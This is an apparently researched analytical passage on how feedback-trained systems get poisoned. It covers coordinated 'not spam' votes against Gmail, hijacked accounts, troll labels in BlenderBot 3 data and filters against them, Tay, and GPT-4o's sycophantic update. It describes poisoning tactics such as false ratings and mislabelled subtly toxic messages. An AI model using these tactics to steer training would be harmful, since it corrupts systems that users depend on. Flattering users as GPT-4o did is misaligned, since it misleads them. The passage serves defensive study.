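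False reports can also go unopposed because honest users vote only when they disagree with the filter. Suppose a spammer sends 10,000 messages, and the filter puts them all in the spam folder. Recipients who agree have nothing to click. If the spammer controls 50 of the receiving accounts and clicks "Not Spam" in each, every vote on those messages favours the spammer. A filter that counted only votes would rate the sender as entirely legitimate. A filter that also counted each of its own classifications as one vote, except where a user had voted, would still count 99.5% of the messages as spam. Taylor and colleagues don't say how Google weighted votes against classifications, but they note that many users hardly ever look in their spam folders.

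Bursztein (2018), then Google's head of anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts took part, how Google detected the attempts, or whether any of them let more spam through. The attempts are good evidence that people repeatedly attack systems of this kind, but not that the attacks work.

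Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address contributes to the training data, for instance by giving less weight to each additional report. If each report from an account counted half as much as the one before, a thousand reports would count for less than two full reports. Bursztein also recommends comparing the new filter with the old one on the same traffic before release, and testing it on a fixed set of known spam and legitimate mail.

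A limit on each account does little against an attacker with many accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examines four months of votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which kept their sending addresses in use for longer. The paper's method grouped accounts by voting behaviour and found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as existing grouping methods at finding hijacked accounts that sent spam. Many of these accounts presumably belonged to real people with ordinary histories, which would make them harder to spot than accounts a spammer had just opened.

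### What a public test of BlenderBot 3 found

Companies rarely publish the data their users send, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of it is hostile. Meta did publish such data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to US adults in August 2022. The public test produced no known case of users steering the model. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) said in *BlenderBot 3* that they would train on users' conversations in large batches rather than update the model as each conversation came in, so nothing people typed could change its weights during the test.

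*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early check of 527 user messages from 81 conversations. It found that 31% of the messages were poor, and that 42% of the poor ones, or about 13% of all messages, were rude or inappropriate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a larger check, in which paid raters judged about 7,000 user messages and found 34% poor and 10% inappropriate.

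Xu and colleagues also classed about 30% of users as adversarial, a figure that depends heavily on a division they call relatively arbitrary. They counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flagged messages were enough.

People who were rude to the bot still gave mostly useful ratings. Paid raters approved of 81% of the answers this adversarial group had liked and 77% of those it had left unrated. In the other conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the adversarial group's feedback was genuine, so discarding all of it would lose useful ratings.

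Complaints were less reliable, even from polite users. Paid raters approved of 54% of the answers that users in ordinary conversations had marked as nonsensical. Much of this may be honest disagreement between users and raters about what makes a good reply.

Xu and colleagues found that raters, by majority vote, approved of 90% of the answers users had liked. Shuster and colleagues had reported only 70%, but they counted an answer as disliked if any one of three paid raters disliked it. Under that rule, if each rater independently rejected acceptable answers 10% of the time, 27% of acceptable answers would be counted as disliked.

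### Filtering out the trolls

Ju and colleagues tested ways to remove hostile data. Simulated users each sent about ten messages and labelled them safe or unsafe, and a small model learned from 200 of these examples to classify messages. One filter trained copies of the model on part of the data and used them to predict the remaining labels. It then dropped individual labels that differed from the predictions, all the data from users whose labels differed too often, or both.

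The table shows the final model's error rate when half the users were trolls. In the first test, trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In the second, they sent only subtly toxic messages and marked them all as safe. With no trolls and no filter, the error rate was 4%.

| What the filter removes | Mostly wrong labels | Toxic messages marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
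| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| All the trolls' bad data, identified perfectly | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked well in the first test because trolls tended to misbehave repeatedly. In the second test, all three filters made the model worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues point out that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the subtly toxic messages, so the filters had nothing to compare the false labels with. Attackers have the same advantage when they supply all the ratings on an obscure subject, as in the experiments with hostile ratings.

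Xu and colleagues applied a similar filter to real ratings from BlenderBot 3, but the gain was small. They trained a reward model on 94,428 users' reactions and tested it on answers that three paid raters had judged unanimously. Removing unreliable users raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 paid raters' judgements instead gave 88.8%, but this model had an advantage because paid raters had also supplied the test's correct answers.

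They then trained a new chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, using a reward model built from existing safety data and both kinds of rating. Paid raters judged 94.4% of its answers good, compared with 85.3% for the original. In earlier tests on a smaller version with 3 billion weights, training it to imitate everything users had typed lowered the share of answers that the reward model rated good from 83% to 79%.

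After training on the reward model's labels, the smaller version gave safe replies in 59.8% of the most hostile conversations, down from 64.2%. The figure rose above 99% when the researchers added examples of changing the subject in unsafe conversations. They also tried adding examples of when not to change the subject, to keep the model from doing so in safe conversations.

### Why the known cases can't give a rate

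| Case | Did users' input change the weights? | How many people it took | How it came to light | How the operator responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Not established | One for each dictated tweet | Offensive public posts | Deleted tweets and took the bot offline |
| GPT-4o | Yes, along with other changes | Not published | Monitoring and users' feedback after release | Changed the system prompt, then restored the previous version |
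| Gmail | Clicks fed the filter, but the effect of the attacks is unpublished | Not published | Google detected it, but did not say how | Not published |
| BlenderBot 3 | Only in a version trained later | No steering reported | Researchers analysed the conversations | Filtered ratings before training |

Even a much longer list wouldn't show how often steering happens. The number of public cases is

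attempts × share that succeed × share of those noticed × share of those published

Suppose five successful attempts to steer a model are public. If operators notice half of all successes and publish a tenth of those, there were about 100 successes. If they notice 90% and publish half of those, there were about 11. There is no reliable estimate of either share. An estimate that included accidental steering, such as GPT-4o's, could not start from the number of attempts.

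Failed attempts usually leave no public record. We know that people spent hours provoking Tay before anyone found the command only because they discussed it on an open message board. Successful attempts can also stay hidden. Ramachandran and colleagues found the hijacked accounts in old voting data, where existing methods couldn't separate their votes from ordinary ones. In 2014 a programmer, Anthony Garvan, released a game called Bot or Not?, whose chatbot learned from players and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. According to NDTV, Garvan disclosed this only when Tay was in the news two years later.

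One company's releases also can't establish how often ratings distort updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrew one for sycophancy, but the others could have shifted in ways that nobody tested for. People are also discussing this model only because one of its updates went wrong.

Some kinds of change are also more likely to be noticed than others. Thousands of people could see Tay's tweets, and GPT-4o's flattery appeared in conversations on every subject. A preference for one obscure library would affect only the few people who asked about it, and most of them would have no reason to complain. None of the four cases involves a change this narrow, but that would be true whether such steering was rare or common.
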